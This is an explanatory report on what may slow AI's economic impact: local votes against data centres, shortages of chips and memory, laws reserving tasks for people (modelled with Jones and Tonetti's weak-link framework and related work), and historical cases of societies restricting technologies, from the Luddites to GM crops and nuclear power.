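On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, by the broadcaster CNBC's count. Most of the measures would restrict construction. Voters sided against the data centres in nearly every case, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents mostly complain about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, but the votes also came amid wider unease about AI.

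A local refusal to allow a data centre has only a small effect on the world's AI computing power. The New Carlisle site has 700,000 of the roughly 40 million H100-equivalents running worldwide. If a vote delayed a site of that size by a year, the world would have just under 2% less AI computing power during that year, a loss equal to about 3 million AI workers in the central case. The loss would be smaller if the company found another town or put the chips in a finished building. As long as memory limits the number of chips, blocking a site mostly changes where they run, much as a city that bans robotaxis sends scarce cars elsewhere.

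Refusals will matter more if they spread to the places that can supply a gigawatt of power soon, because there are few such places. They would also matter more once memory stops being scarce, because sites and electricity could then limit how many chips can run. Companies can answer some of the complaints by paying for their own power plants and grid upgrades, so that households don't pay for them in their bills. That would raise the price of computing a little, but it might avoid years of delay.

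### How quickly can money relieve the shortage?

A single company can escape a chip shortage by outbidding others, but the industry as a whole is limited by how many chips are made. According to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing fourfold a year. The supply of new computing power grows only about 2.5-fold a year, so Anthropic has to take a larger share of it or pay higher prices.

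Investment increased packaging capacity almost fivefold in two years. Memory production is slower to expand because manufacturers need new factories and are cautious about building them. They lost billions in 2023 after building too much during the previous boom, and they know that AI customers could cut their orders before a new factory opens. Long contracts reduce that risk, which is one reason so much of the supply is already committed to AI companies.

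Money for the buildout may also become harder to find. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow or draw on savings to keep building at the same pace.

Lenders will want to know whether customers will pay for all this computing power. Li and Bye estimate that the leading AI developers' revenues will reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 if they keep growing fivefold a year. But even if only a fifth of the planned computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion. Unless demand grows faster, prices will fall sharply or some of the chips will stand idle. The shortage of 2026 could turn into a glut before the new memory factories open, particularly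 if firms are slow to reorganise their work.

Spending more money hardly shortens some of the delays in expanding supply. A wafer takes months to pass through a factory, and another $10 billion would not reduce that by much. ASML depends on a single German company, Zeiss, for mirrors that take about a year to make. Permits and grid connections depend on officials, neighbours and utilities, who may have no reason to hurry. A memory factory begun in December 2026 would probably add nothing to supply before 2029. By contrast, a more efficient model can raise the output of every chip already running as soon as its developer releases it.

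## How much can one blocked task hold back a whole economy?

Even with unlimited chips, AI cannot take over work that a law or contract reserves for people. If the rest of the economy depends on that work, this restriction can limit output far beyond the protected occupation. Economists call such a task a weak link. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 because a rubber seal failed. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) uses the example of computers. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate.

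### The ceiling on output

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models the economy around weak links. Output requires many tasks, each of which can be done by people or machines. Firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below one, every task is essential, and a limited amount of any one task keeps output finite even with an infinite amount of all the others.

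A rule that reserves a task for people stops firms from switching, however cheap the machine becomes. To find the cost, divide all tasks into reserved tasks, R, and other tasks, O. Output Y is then given by

Y^(−a) = u × R^(−a) + v × O^(−a), where a = (1 − σ)/σ

and u and v are fixed weights. Because a is positive, the last term shrinks to zero as O grows without limit. In a competitive economy, the first term's share of the total equals the reserved tasks' share of all costs, s. Once the last term has gone, Y^(−a) is s times what it was, so output has risen by the factor

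s^(−σ/(1 − σ))

Output cannot rise further unless people do more of the reserved work. The table shows the factor by which output grows if reserved tasks start at 10% of costs.

| σ | Other tasks grow tenfold | Other tasks grow a hundredfold | Other tasks become unlimited | Unlimited, and reserved tasks grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 | 100 |
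| 0.75 | 7.2 | 39 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

At σ = 0.25, the economy has almost reached its ceiling by the time the other tasks have grown tenfold. At σ = 0.75, the ceiling is too high to matter for generations. Even the lowest ceiling leaves room for a lot of growth, since an economy growing at 2% a year would take about 39 years to reach it.

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, which gives a ceiling of 2.7. They base this on studies of how easily firms substitute equipment for labour, most of which find values between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat those values as upper limits on σ because firms can also change which tasks machines do. They also note that computers' share of business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, although computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share would have risen.

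With a σ this low, most of the gains from automation come late. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited software would raise output by less than 1%. If AI did an unlimited amount of the work that now makes up a third of the economy, output would rise by just under 20%.

The ceiling therefore depends on exactly which tasks the law reserves for humans. English solicitors, for instance, are responsible for the letters that Garfield AI writes, but do not have to write them. If a law reserved only checking and approval, and these tasks made up 1% of costs instead of 10%, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 would be 100 instead of 10.

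### Who may enter the reserved work?

Except in the last column of the table, the figures so far assume that the amount of reserved work is fixed. But people whose work AI has taken over could move into it. If a tenth of workers do the reserved tasks and everyone else joins them, they can do ten times as much, and the ceiling rises tenfold, from 10 to 100 at σ = 0.5. If limited training places and licensing exams let the profession only double, the ceiling rises only to 20. Barriers to entering a protected occupation can therefore hold back output as much as the protection itself.

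Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a computer model of AI and the economy, lets users assume either that workers move freely into the tasks AI cannot yet do or that they never move at all. Epoch AI says the choice usually makes only a modest difference to growth. This is probably because AI eventually does every task in the model, so no task stays blocked for long. If some tasks were permanently reserved for people, the difference would be much larger.

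AI can also help the people who do reserved work. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) points out that in Jones and Tonetti's model, machines replace people at tasks but never assist them. In the Swedish mammogram trial, screening with AI needed 44% fewer readings, so the same radiologists could have screened nearly 1.8 times as many women. A similar gain in all reserved work would raise a ceiling of 10 to about 18.

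Union contracts rarely reserve a task for people across the whole economy, because firms without a union can automate the same work. Suppose every American union contract kept AI out and no other firm could do that work. Union contracts cover 11.2% of workers, and labour receives about two thirds of national income, so the reserved tasks would make up about 7.5% of costs. Output could still rise threefold if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) were 0.3, and thirteenfold if it were 0.5. Licensing laws are more likely to create a weak link because they bind every firm in a state, just as the dockworkers' contract binds employers along a whole coast.

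### What if automation had stopped in 1950?

Jones and Tonetti also used the model to estimate how much past growth came from automation. They imagined that machines in US private business had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no more tasks. Productivity, measured as output relative to both labour and equipment, grew by 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023. Without new automation, at least 87% of that annual growth would have disappeared, and productivity would have risen by about 12% over the whole period instead of 140%.

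The effect is so large because machines improved much faster than people did, by at least 3.6 percentage points a year at the average task. The share of tasks done by machines also rose from 33% to 81%, so this improvement reached more of the economy. If machines had kept doing only the tasks they did in 1950, those tasks would have become so cheap that improving them further would hardly have mattered.

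This restriction covers two thirds of all tasks, so it is much broader than reserving one profession. The estimate also assumes that engineers would have improved machines just as quickly with no new tasks to sell them for. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that research would probably have shifted. Changing σ to 0.1 lowers the lost growth to 57%, while changing it to 0.5 raises the loss to 134%, meaning productivity would have fallen.

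### Two forecasts for AI

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti added research to the model. In this version, new ideas improve machines, which take over more tasks, including some in research, and so help produce more ideas. The pair ran the model with two calibrations (sets of numbers chosen to match past data).

In the first scenario, AI continues the automation of the past 70 years. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at today's growth rate. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite around 2060. No real economy can have infinite income, so that date only shows when growth in the model runs out of control.

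Jones and Tonetti also tried each calibration with the assumption that machines can never do 3% of tasks. These tasks limit growth sooner when AI takes over the others faster. With slow automation, they make no visible difference for 75 years, because people are still doing many other tasks. With fast automation, they prevent the explosion, and growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve.

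### How ChatGPT counted the automated tasks

Most of the data come from official statistics, but no agency records which tasks machines have taken over, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate this. The tool listed at least 100 essential tasks for each industry, all of which people could do in principle, and estimated how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. Jones and Tonetti then averaged the estimates, weighting every task equally.

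Splitting one task into two can change such an average, and the estimates have no margin of error yet. Jones and Tonetti also made a mistake in the published instructions for the car industry, where they asked ChatGPT to consider the share of farms that had automated each task. They plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times. When they halved the automation rate as a check, machines' lead over people fell from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and they gave no figure for the growth lost by stopping in 1950.

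The forecasts depend on the same measurement. A rough rule from the model shows whether growth will explode:

feedback = (growth in people's productivity + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / growth of the economy

If the feedback is above one, growth keeps accelerating until it explodes. In private business, machines take over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. With people improving by 0.5% a year and the economy growing by 3%, the feedback is 0.98. An automation rate of 1.75% would raise it to one, and that difference is well within any plausible error in ChatGPT's estimates. But if the feedback were just above one, growth would accelerate very slowly. In the computer industry, the automation rate is about 4% and the feedback is 2.1.

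The results have also changed between versions. Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI* summarises a February 2026 talk in which Jones and Tonetti attributed around half of past growth to automation. The 87% figure comes from their March version. By May, Jones's slides showed growth in the fast case reaching 13% by 2040 instead of nearly 10%.

### Would firms find a way around the missing task?

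Coey's main objection is that new ideas in the model improve machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern, but companies would really concentrate their research on the scarce tasks, because those would pay best. He adds that the model leaves out AI that improves itself and digital workers whose numbers can grow much faster than the human workforce. Estimates from past decades may also be a poor guide if AI changes how research works. Coey admits that he has no rival model.

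Even where the law bars machines from a task, research can make the task less necessary. If a blood test could find the same cancers as a mammogram, American clinics would need fewer mammograms, which only physicians may interpret there. Finding such alternatives takes time, so σ is probably higher over twenty years than over one, and the long-run ceiling is probably higher than short-run evidence suggests.

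Jones and Tonetti's model allows for new ways of doing an old task, such as tilling a field with a tractor instead of an ox. But its list of tasks is fixed, so a firm cannot redesign its product to avoid one of them. The blogger Bayesian Investor thinks the model would predict much faster growth if it assumed faster automation. He expects robots to match typical workers at general labour by about 2030, and the economy to be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040. Most weak links would then be things like energy instead of human labour.

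He is right that Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, can show little of the recent progress in AI. But his forecast extends METR's time horizons from software to physical work, where progress also depends on hardware. In it, he also says little about legal limits. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep caring for dementia patients, rewiring buildings and teaching kindergarten for several decades. American states generally license nurses, electricians and teachers, so the law could still reserve much of this work for people even if robots became good at it.

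### Work that growth can do without

A single σ for the whole economy treats all tasks as equally hard to replace. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, divides work into two kinds. Output cannot keep growing unless bottleneck work grows too or becomes infinitely valuable. His examples include producing energy, delivering goods, advancing science and keeping order. Supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality and design, can stay fixed while the economy grows, without becoming extremely expensive.

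Restrepo assumes that AI can do every task with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Under these assumptions, machines eventually do all bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them, and output grows as fast as computing power. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human because automating it is not worth the computing power. On this view, a law that reserved hotel reception for people would not slow long-run growth, but one that reserved all freight work for people might.

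It is hard to tell in advance which tasks are essential to growth and which are supplementary. Restrepo lists the work of judges as supplementary, but a growing economy also produces more disputes, and firms may hesitate to sign contracts if courts take years to enforce them. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, question some of his other assumptions. They argue that growth may continue even if AI can do only some tasks, provided those tasks are enough to keep output rising. But they also warn that scarce materials and expensive computing could limit growth, and that people spend more on health care and education as they get richer. Both fields employ many licensed workers, so the tasks reserved for them could become a larger share of the economy.

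In Restrepo's model, firms may automate any task once it is profitable, but a law reserving some tasks for people would prevent this. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds essential physical tasks that machines can never do, and the same mathematics applies to tasks that machines are not allowed to do. Bara sets σ equal to one, so these tasks put no ceiling on output. If reserved tasks receive 10% of income, computing power grows by 20% a year and human work does not grow, output still grows by 18% a year. With σ below one, growth would eventually fall to the rate at which people improve, which is 0.5% a year in Jones and Tonetti's model. Depending on σ, the same reservation could therefore reduce growth only slightly or remove nearly all of it.

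### What GATE leaves out

*GATE* includes much of what the simple ceiling leaves out. In its model, investment buys chips and research, which let AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Building chips and factories too quickly raises their cost. Tasks are complements, as in Jones and Tonetti's model, and users can add a resource in fixed supply, such as land.

Epoch AI says its model leaves out AI's ability to speed up research in other fields, which could make the growth forecasts too low, and the possibility of data running short, which could make them too high. The model also distinguishes tasks only by how complex they are, so it does not separate physical from mental work.

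Users of the model can simulate regulation by capping the size of AI training runs or taxing chips. Both slow progress across the whole economy, unlike a prescribing rule that protects one profession. The model also assumes that AI can do every task once developers have enough computing power. It could be adapted so that automation stops short of 100%, but the published version can't be used to estimate how much a task permanently reserved for humans would hold back the economy.

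### Weak links that a vote can remove

When a task is a weak link because AI cannot do it, fixing that takes research, and progress is usually gradual. But when a law or contract reserves the task for people, a vote, a court ruling or a new contract can lift the restriction in a day. If AI can already do the work, the gain then comes as fast as firms can reorganise.

That gain grows the longer the rule remains. In the table's middle row, output is 5.3 times its starting level when the other tasks have grown tenfold. If AI could then expand the reserved tasks tenfold too, output would nearly double, to 10 times its starting level. Once the other tasks have grown a hundredfold, opening the reserved tasks to the same growth would raise output from 9.2 to 100 times its starting level.

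The people who do reserved work would become very rich. In the tenfold case, their share of all income rises from 10% to 53%, and if their number stays the same, each earns about 28 times as much as before. Everyone else would have a growing reason to abolish the rule or enter the profession. The protected workers would also have more to lose if the rule were abolished, and more money to spend defending it.

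A legislature can also create a weak link by banning a use of AI that already works, as Illinois did with therapy. Jones and Tonetti rule this out by assuming that a task never returns to people once machines have taken it over. A ban holds the economy back less if customers can buy the service from another state or country. It may also have an end date, as the East Coast dockworkers' ban on full automation does.

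## How long have societies held back earlier technologies?

The East Coast dockworkers' ban expires in 2030, but many restrictions on technology have no end date. Some earlier restrictions failed within two years, while others have lasted for generations.

### English clothworkers and farm labourers

On 11 March 1811, armed workers attacked a stocking workshop near Nottingham and destroyed its wide knitting frames, which made cheap seamed stockings. They claimed to follow a "General Ludd" and became known as Luddites. By February 1812 they had smashed about a thousand frames worth £6,000 to £10,000, according to The Victorian Web. Britain had nearly 30,000 frames by a contemporary count, so the Luddites destroyed only about 3%.

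The attacks spread to Yorkshire's woollen mills and Manchester's cotton mills, and the government sent some 13,000 troops, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher. At a shilling a day each, their pay would have exceeded the value of the broken frames within about two weeks. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and 17 men were hanged at York in January 1813 (History Revealed's *Your guide to the Luddite movement*). The main wave ended by December 1812, partly because the economy improved, though scattered attacks continued until 1817.

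Woollen workers had resisted machinery much more successfully when the law protected them. In 1551, Parliament banned the gig mill, a machine that raised the nap on cloth. Mokyr (1992), in *Technological Inertia in Economic History*, finds that the ban held until the last decades of the eighteenth century. Parliament repealed it in 1809, three years before Yorkshire's Luddites began attacking finishing machines. The delay contributed to the woollen industry's decline in the western counties, where workers resisted machinery most effectively.

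Violence sometimes slowed the spread of machines too. Weavers rioted against power looms in the 1820s without slowing them, but farm labourers did slow the spread of threshing machines with the "Captain Swing" riots of 1830 to 1832. *Rage Against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2017) reported that adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas with riots. The summary of the 2020 published version omits this claim but keeps the finding that the machines caused unrest, particularly where other jobs were scarce. The labourers may have succeeded partly because farmers gained little from the machines. Farmers paid local taxes to support unemployed labourers, so replacing workers saved less than their wages.

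### Red flags and petrol pumps

Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Each vehicle needed a crew of at least three, one of whom walked 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Steam engines damaged roads and frightened horses, but the rules also suited people who made their living from horses. Parliament relaxed the flag rule in 1878. In 1896, after lobbying by motorists and would-be manufacturers, it freed vehicles under three tons from most restrictions.

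The law lasted 31 years, but it delayed the car by much less, because Karl Benz did not patent his until 1886. French firms were selling cars by the early 1890s, so British industry lost perhaps five to ten years. The setback didn't last, and by 1914, Mokyr notes, Britain and France each had far more cars than Germany, where blacksmiths, horse breeders and railway investors had joined forces against the car.

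New Jersey has banned drivers from filling their own tanks since 1949. Lawmakers cited the risk of fire, but the ban also protected small petrol stations from self-service rivals that had begun to undercut them. Oregon adopted a similar ban in 1951 and ended it in 2023, which left New Jersey as the only state with one.

Johnson and Romeo (2000) estimated that bans on self-service petrol added three to five cents to the price of a gallon. Drivers in New Jersey buy roughly four billion gallons a year, so the ban would cost the state's residents $120 million to $200 million a year, or about $13 to $22 each. Few people would campaign over that sum, and many like the service. In a 2022 Rutgers University poll, 73% of residents preferred to have someone else pump their petrol.

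### Nuclear power, modified crops and cloning

No American utility began building a new power reactor between 1978 and 2013. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led to stricter federal safety rules, and several states restricted new plants. But utilities had started cancelling orders before the accident, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly and borrowing had become expensive. Regulation therefore explains only part of the 35-year gap. Existing reactors still provide nearly a fifth of the country's electricity.

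Germany went further and closed working reactors. A government that included the Green Party passed a phase-out law in 2002. A later government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then closed eight of the 17 after the Fukushima disaster in Japan in 2011. The last three shut in April 2023. Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2022) estimate that the closures after Fukushima cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from air pollution deaths, because coal replaced much of the lost power. The phase-out is hard to undo because the owners have begun dismantling the plants.

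The European Union approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops between 1998 and 2004. Its farmers still grow only one, an insect-resistant maize, though they feed their animals imported GM soya. A World Trade Organization panel ruled against the delay in approvals in 2006, but in 2015 the EU gave its members the right to ban cultivation, and more than half used it.

Klümper and Qaim (2014) combined 147 studies from around the world and found that GM crops raised yields by 22% and farmers' profits by 68% on average. The gains were larger in developing countries, so Europe probably lost less by restricting them than those averages suggest. The restrictions also did some harm outside Europe. Zambia refused GM food aid during a food shortage in 2002, partly because it feared for its exports to Europe.

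Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. Dozens of countries then banned human reproductive cloning, which would produce a child with nearly the same genes as an existing person. The United States has no federal ban, but its drug regulator claims authority over any attempt. Nobody is known to have cloned a person, although Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys. Dolly was the only success in 277 attempts, so a human trial would risk many miscarriages and sick children. The bans do little harm, because infertile couples have other treatments.

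### Why do people and governments block technology?

In *The Political Economy of Technological Change* (Mokyr, 1997), resistance begins with people who would lose from a market decision and try to move that decision into politics. Markets give opponents little power, because a shopper can refuse to buy GM food but cannot stop anyone else from growing it. Mokyr writes a society's way of deciding as

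G = αM + βD + (1 − α − β)V

M is the market's decision, D is the decision of an authority such as a parliament, court or expert panel, and V is the result of a popular vote. The weights α and β can be read as the shares of decisions that the society leaves to the market and to authorities. Opponents can fight a particular machine, or they can try to lower α, for example by pushing for a rule that requires a licence for every new machine of its kind, so that they don't have to fight each one separately.

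The theory also explains why workers resist more often than owners. The owner of a water mill could buy a steam engine when steam became cheaper, but an older craftsman could not easily replace a lifetime's skill. Winners could in principle compensate losers, but it is hard to identify who lost and how much. Losers organise more easily when they are few, live close together and have much at stake, while each consumer gains only a little from the new technology.

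Whether people who lose out from a new technology can hold it back depends on the authorities. Mokyr argues that Britain industrialised early because its government consistently sided with innovators, even though resistance was common. Competition between states also weakens resistance, because a technology that one ruler blocks can develop in a neighbouring state, which can then export cheaper goods to the country that blocked it.

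*Monopoly Rights* (Prescott and Parente, 1999) estimated how much protected groups could reduce a whole economy's output. In its model, each industry has a coalition of input suppliers, such as workers, that every firm using the existing production process has to hire from. The coalition can insist on inefficient working practices, and a firm with a better process must overcome its resistance before entering the industry. In the model, abolishing these monopolies could roughly triple output with no extra labour or capital. Prescott and Parente contrast this with earlier studies, which had put the losses from monopoly at a few percent of output at most.

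The threefold gain comes from a model in which every industry has such a coalition, so it is a poor guide to the effect of protecting a single trade. New Jersey's ban on self-service petrol, for example, costs its residents a tiny part of their income.

*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) looks at rulers who fear that economic change will cost them power. Suppose a new technology would raise a ruler's tax revenue from 100 to 150. A secure ruler whose chance of keeping power falls only from 95% to 90% expects 135 instead of 95, and allows it. A ruler whose chance falls from 80% to 40% expects 60 instead of 80, and blocks it. A ruler with strong rivals might have a 30% chance either way, so he expects 45 instead of 30 and allows it. Rulers are therefore most likely to block a technology when they face some threat but not fierce competition. Acemoglu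 and Robinson use this to explain why Russia and Austria-Hungary resisted industry in the nineteenth century while Britain and Germany promoted it.

This theory better explains why whole countries fell behind than why a democracy bans one product. German governments were more likely to lose votes by keeping reactors open, and none risked losing power because reactors made the country richer.

### Adoption lags across countries

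Most technologies take decades to reach most countries, even without a ban. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. They inferred each adoption date from the shape of the country's usage curve. Use grows quickly at first and then more slowly, so a country where use is still growing quickly probably adopted the technology recently.

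Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft gave an average adoption lag of 47 years, but lags varied widely. It counted the lag for steam and motor ships from a 1788 patent, and estimated that they were adopted in 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. Differences between technologies explained 54% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries only 18%.

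Adoption lags have become much shorter. The average lag between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country fell by 4.3 years for each decade later that the technology was invented, and this trend began long before computers. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries. The average lag was 75 years for rail freight, 39 for cars, 14 for personal computers, six for the internet and two for 4G mobile networks.

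The lags reported for the newest technologies are probably too short. Fink and colleagues' data on 4G end 14 years after its launch, so they can't include a country that takes 20 years to adopt it. A long lag also doesn't prove that people resisted a technology. Solar power has a lag of 56 years because Fink and colleagues count from the first silicon cell in 1954, when solar electricity was far too expensive for ordinary use.

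A country can also adopt a technology early but use it little. Across all 31 technologies, developing countries that had adopted a technology used it about half as intensively as rich countries. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that such gaps between countries close by about 4% a year, so half the gap remains after 17 years.

### Which restrictions last?

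Five conditions might help a restriction last: a visible danger, a small group with much to lose from the technology, benefits that are small or available in other ways, few suppliers to police, and little foreign competition. The table shows a rough judgement of how well each case fits these conditions.

| Restriction | How long it lasted | Visible danger | Concentrated losers | Small or replaceable benefits | Few suppliers | Little foreign competition |
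|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddite attacks | Mainly two years | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Gig-mill ban | Over 200 years | No | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| British road locomotives | 31 years | Yes | Yes | Until about 1890 | Yes | Until about 1890 |
| New American reactors | 35 years | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| German nuclear power | Since 2002 | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
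| GM crops in the EU | Since 1998 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Human cloning | Since about 1997 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New Jersey self-service | Since 1949 | Slight | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The best explanation for the cases where resistance lasted is that the technology's benefits were small or replaceable. Scribes' guilds fought the printing press in the 1460s and soon lost, because its benefits were enormous. But printers' guilds then blocked improvements to the press for centuries, and as late as 1772 the guild in Basel stopped one of its members from building a better press out of metal. The main exception is the gig mill, which saved a great deal of labour but stayed illegal. The explanation may also be circular, because a technology's benefits can look small simply because nobody used it.

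A restriction can also end because the benefits it blocks grow too large to give up. Cars were harder to do without than slow traction engines. The same may be happening with American nuclear power. Data centres need so much electricity that in 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a closed reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner plans to restart.

Visible danger helps to start a restriction but isn't needed to keep it. The Fukushima accident sped up Germany's phase-out of nuclear power. But Europe has kept its limits on GM crops even though people elsewhere have eaten these crops for decades without confirmed harm. New Jersey still has a fire-safety rule against drivers filling their own tanks, although drivers in the other 49 states do so. Mokyr warns that established firms sometimes use safety as a pretext for protecting their business.

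How much a particular group stands to lose from a technology is, on its own, a poor guide to whether the technology will be held back. Handloom weavers had as much to lose as any group in British history, but they failed to stop the power loom. Human cloning was restricted even though hardly anyone's livelihood depended on stopping it. Moral objections and public fear sustained the restrictions on cloning, GM crops and German nuclear reactors. Mokyr also describes such resistance from people with no financial stake in the old technology.

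A ban is easier to enforce when there are few suppliers, but it may matter more whether people can hide what they are doing. A government can find every nuclear reactor, and New Jersey, which bans self-service petrol, can easily find its thousands of pumps. Brazilian farmers, however, planted GM soya smuggled from Argentina for years before their government legalised it. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that regulators can prevent an invention more easily than they can stop it spreading, because other countries can copy designs that already exist. That helps the ban on human cloning, since nobody has yet shown how to do it safely.

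England's western clothworkers lost out mainly to competitors in Yorkshire, but foreign competition put pressure on Britain's road laws. It can put little pressure on New Jersey's ban on self-service petrol, because nobody can import the service of filling a tank. The EU's GM rules are a less clear example of a restriction sheltered from foreign competition. European farmers compete with growers who use GM seed, but tariffs and subsidies protect them from some of that competition. Mokyr considers open trade the best guarantee that a country will use the best technology, though he adds that the United States innovated rapidly behind high tariffs.

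### The technologies missing from the list

A list of famous cases makes resistance look less effective than it was, because a technology suppressed early may leave no trace. People remember the Luddites because the machines they opposed spread anyway, while few have heard of the gig mill. The data on adoption lags have the same bias, because Fink and colleagues chose technologies that became common in both rich and poor countries, which excludes any that most countries rejected.

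Some researchers have looked for technologies that people held back. Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) argues that many promising technologies were delayed or never built, although people at the time thought them inevitable. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases but says that many need much more investigation. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on detailed studies of nuclear power, trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and geoengineering, which means altering the climate on purpose, for instance by reflecting sunlight. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* values geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.

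Searching for cases of restraint creates the opposite bias. It can make resistance look too powerful, because some of the abandoned technologies may have failed for reasons other than resistance. Airships disappeared after the world switched to aeroplanes, and Mokyr points out that nobody can know how safe and fast airships would have become with more development.

Long restrictions are also more likely to be noticed than short ones. Suppose that each year a country imposes ten restrictions that last two years and one that lasts 40. In a typical year, 20 of the short ones and 40 of the long ones are in force. Two thirds of the entries on a list of restrictions in force would be long ones, although only one in eleven new restrictions lasts that long.

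## Would these limits hold if AI could do almost any job?

No earlier technology could do nearly every task people are paid for, so history is a limited guide to how long societies would resist one that could. Broadly capable AI, which would do those tasks at lower cost than people, does not exist yet. If it arrives, it will test every friction at once. It could remove some by doing the work that causes them, and it would make the others more expensive to keep.

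### The argument that regulation would give way

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, review the arguments for and against explosive growth, which they define as world output growing by more than 30% a year. An economy today can reinvest its output in machines, but it cannot manufacture workers. AI that replaces workers removes this limit, because extra output can buy more AI workers, who produce more output and more ideas. Growth then keeps accelerating if

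β + λ/φ > 1

β measures how strongly output responds to more machines and AI workers, and equals one if doubling them doubles output. The ratio λ/φ measures how strongly research effort improves technology, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu take a value of 0.32 from a study of the US economy, so β only has to exceed 0.68.

Cheap AI workers could produce explosive growth even without new ideas. In a simpler model, growth passes 30% a year if

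cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of income that the economy saves and invests. At a cost of $15,000, their rough estimate, s has to be about 20%. At twice that cost it has to be 32%, a rate that some East Asian countries have exceeded, so expensive computing need not prevent explosive growth. Physical work is harder. If every AI worker also needed a robot at $100,000, roughly the price they give for an industrial welding robot, s would have to be 83%.

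Erdil and Besiroglu list three ways governments could hold AI back: restricting large training runs, barring AI from certain work in places such as courtrooms and hospitals, and using intellectual property law to keep data from developers. They think these measures are unlikely to block explosive growth, because output might rise by several orders of magnitude, which gives governments a strong reason to allow AI. A country that allowed it while others did not could also gain a large military advantage.

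Restrictions on training also get harder to enforce as training requires less computing. Suppose a government allows only training runs a hundredth of the size that broadly capable AI needs. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that the computing needed for a given ability halves every nine to 16 months. At that rate, broadly capable AI could be trained within the limit after five to nine years, unless the government kept lowering the limit and inspecting smaller and smaller computers.

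Reserving some work for people might not prevent explosive growth either. If a tenth of tasks are reserved, workers can move freely into them, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, output can still rise up to a hundredfold, as calculated earlier. That is enough for 17 years of growth at 30% a year.

Their historical example is England, which tried from the 1780s to the 1840s to stop skilled workers from emigrating and machines from leaving the country, but smugglers defeated the ban. The ban's failure is good evidence that a country cannot keep a valuable technology to itself, but weaker evidence that it cannot refuse one at home. England refused the gig mill for over 200 years.

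Erdil and Besiroglu accept that regulation may delay AI's effects, but doubt that it could keep growth at its historical rate for several decades. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. A thirty-year delay would fit both that forecast and the view that AI will take decades to change the economy.

### Could institutions cope with 30% growth?

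The economist Samuel Hammond expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but only for a time. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), he objects that forecasts of explosive growth depend on very small differences in their assumptions. With β at 0.7 and λ/φ at 0.32, the sum is 1.02 and growth explodes. If λ/φ fell to 0.25, the sum would be 0.95 and growth would not explode. Hammond expects the return on research to fall unless there is a major technological breakthrough. But the figure of 0.32 already assumes that ideas keep getting harder to find at the past rate, so his objection requires them to get even harder to find than that rate implies.

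Hammond also argues that people can consume only so much, since even the rich have only 24 hours in a day. That limit is probably a long way off. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that in most countries, giving everyone the living standard of the richest residents would multiply output many times, with no new technology.

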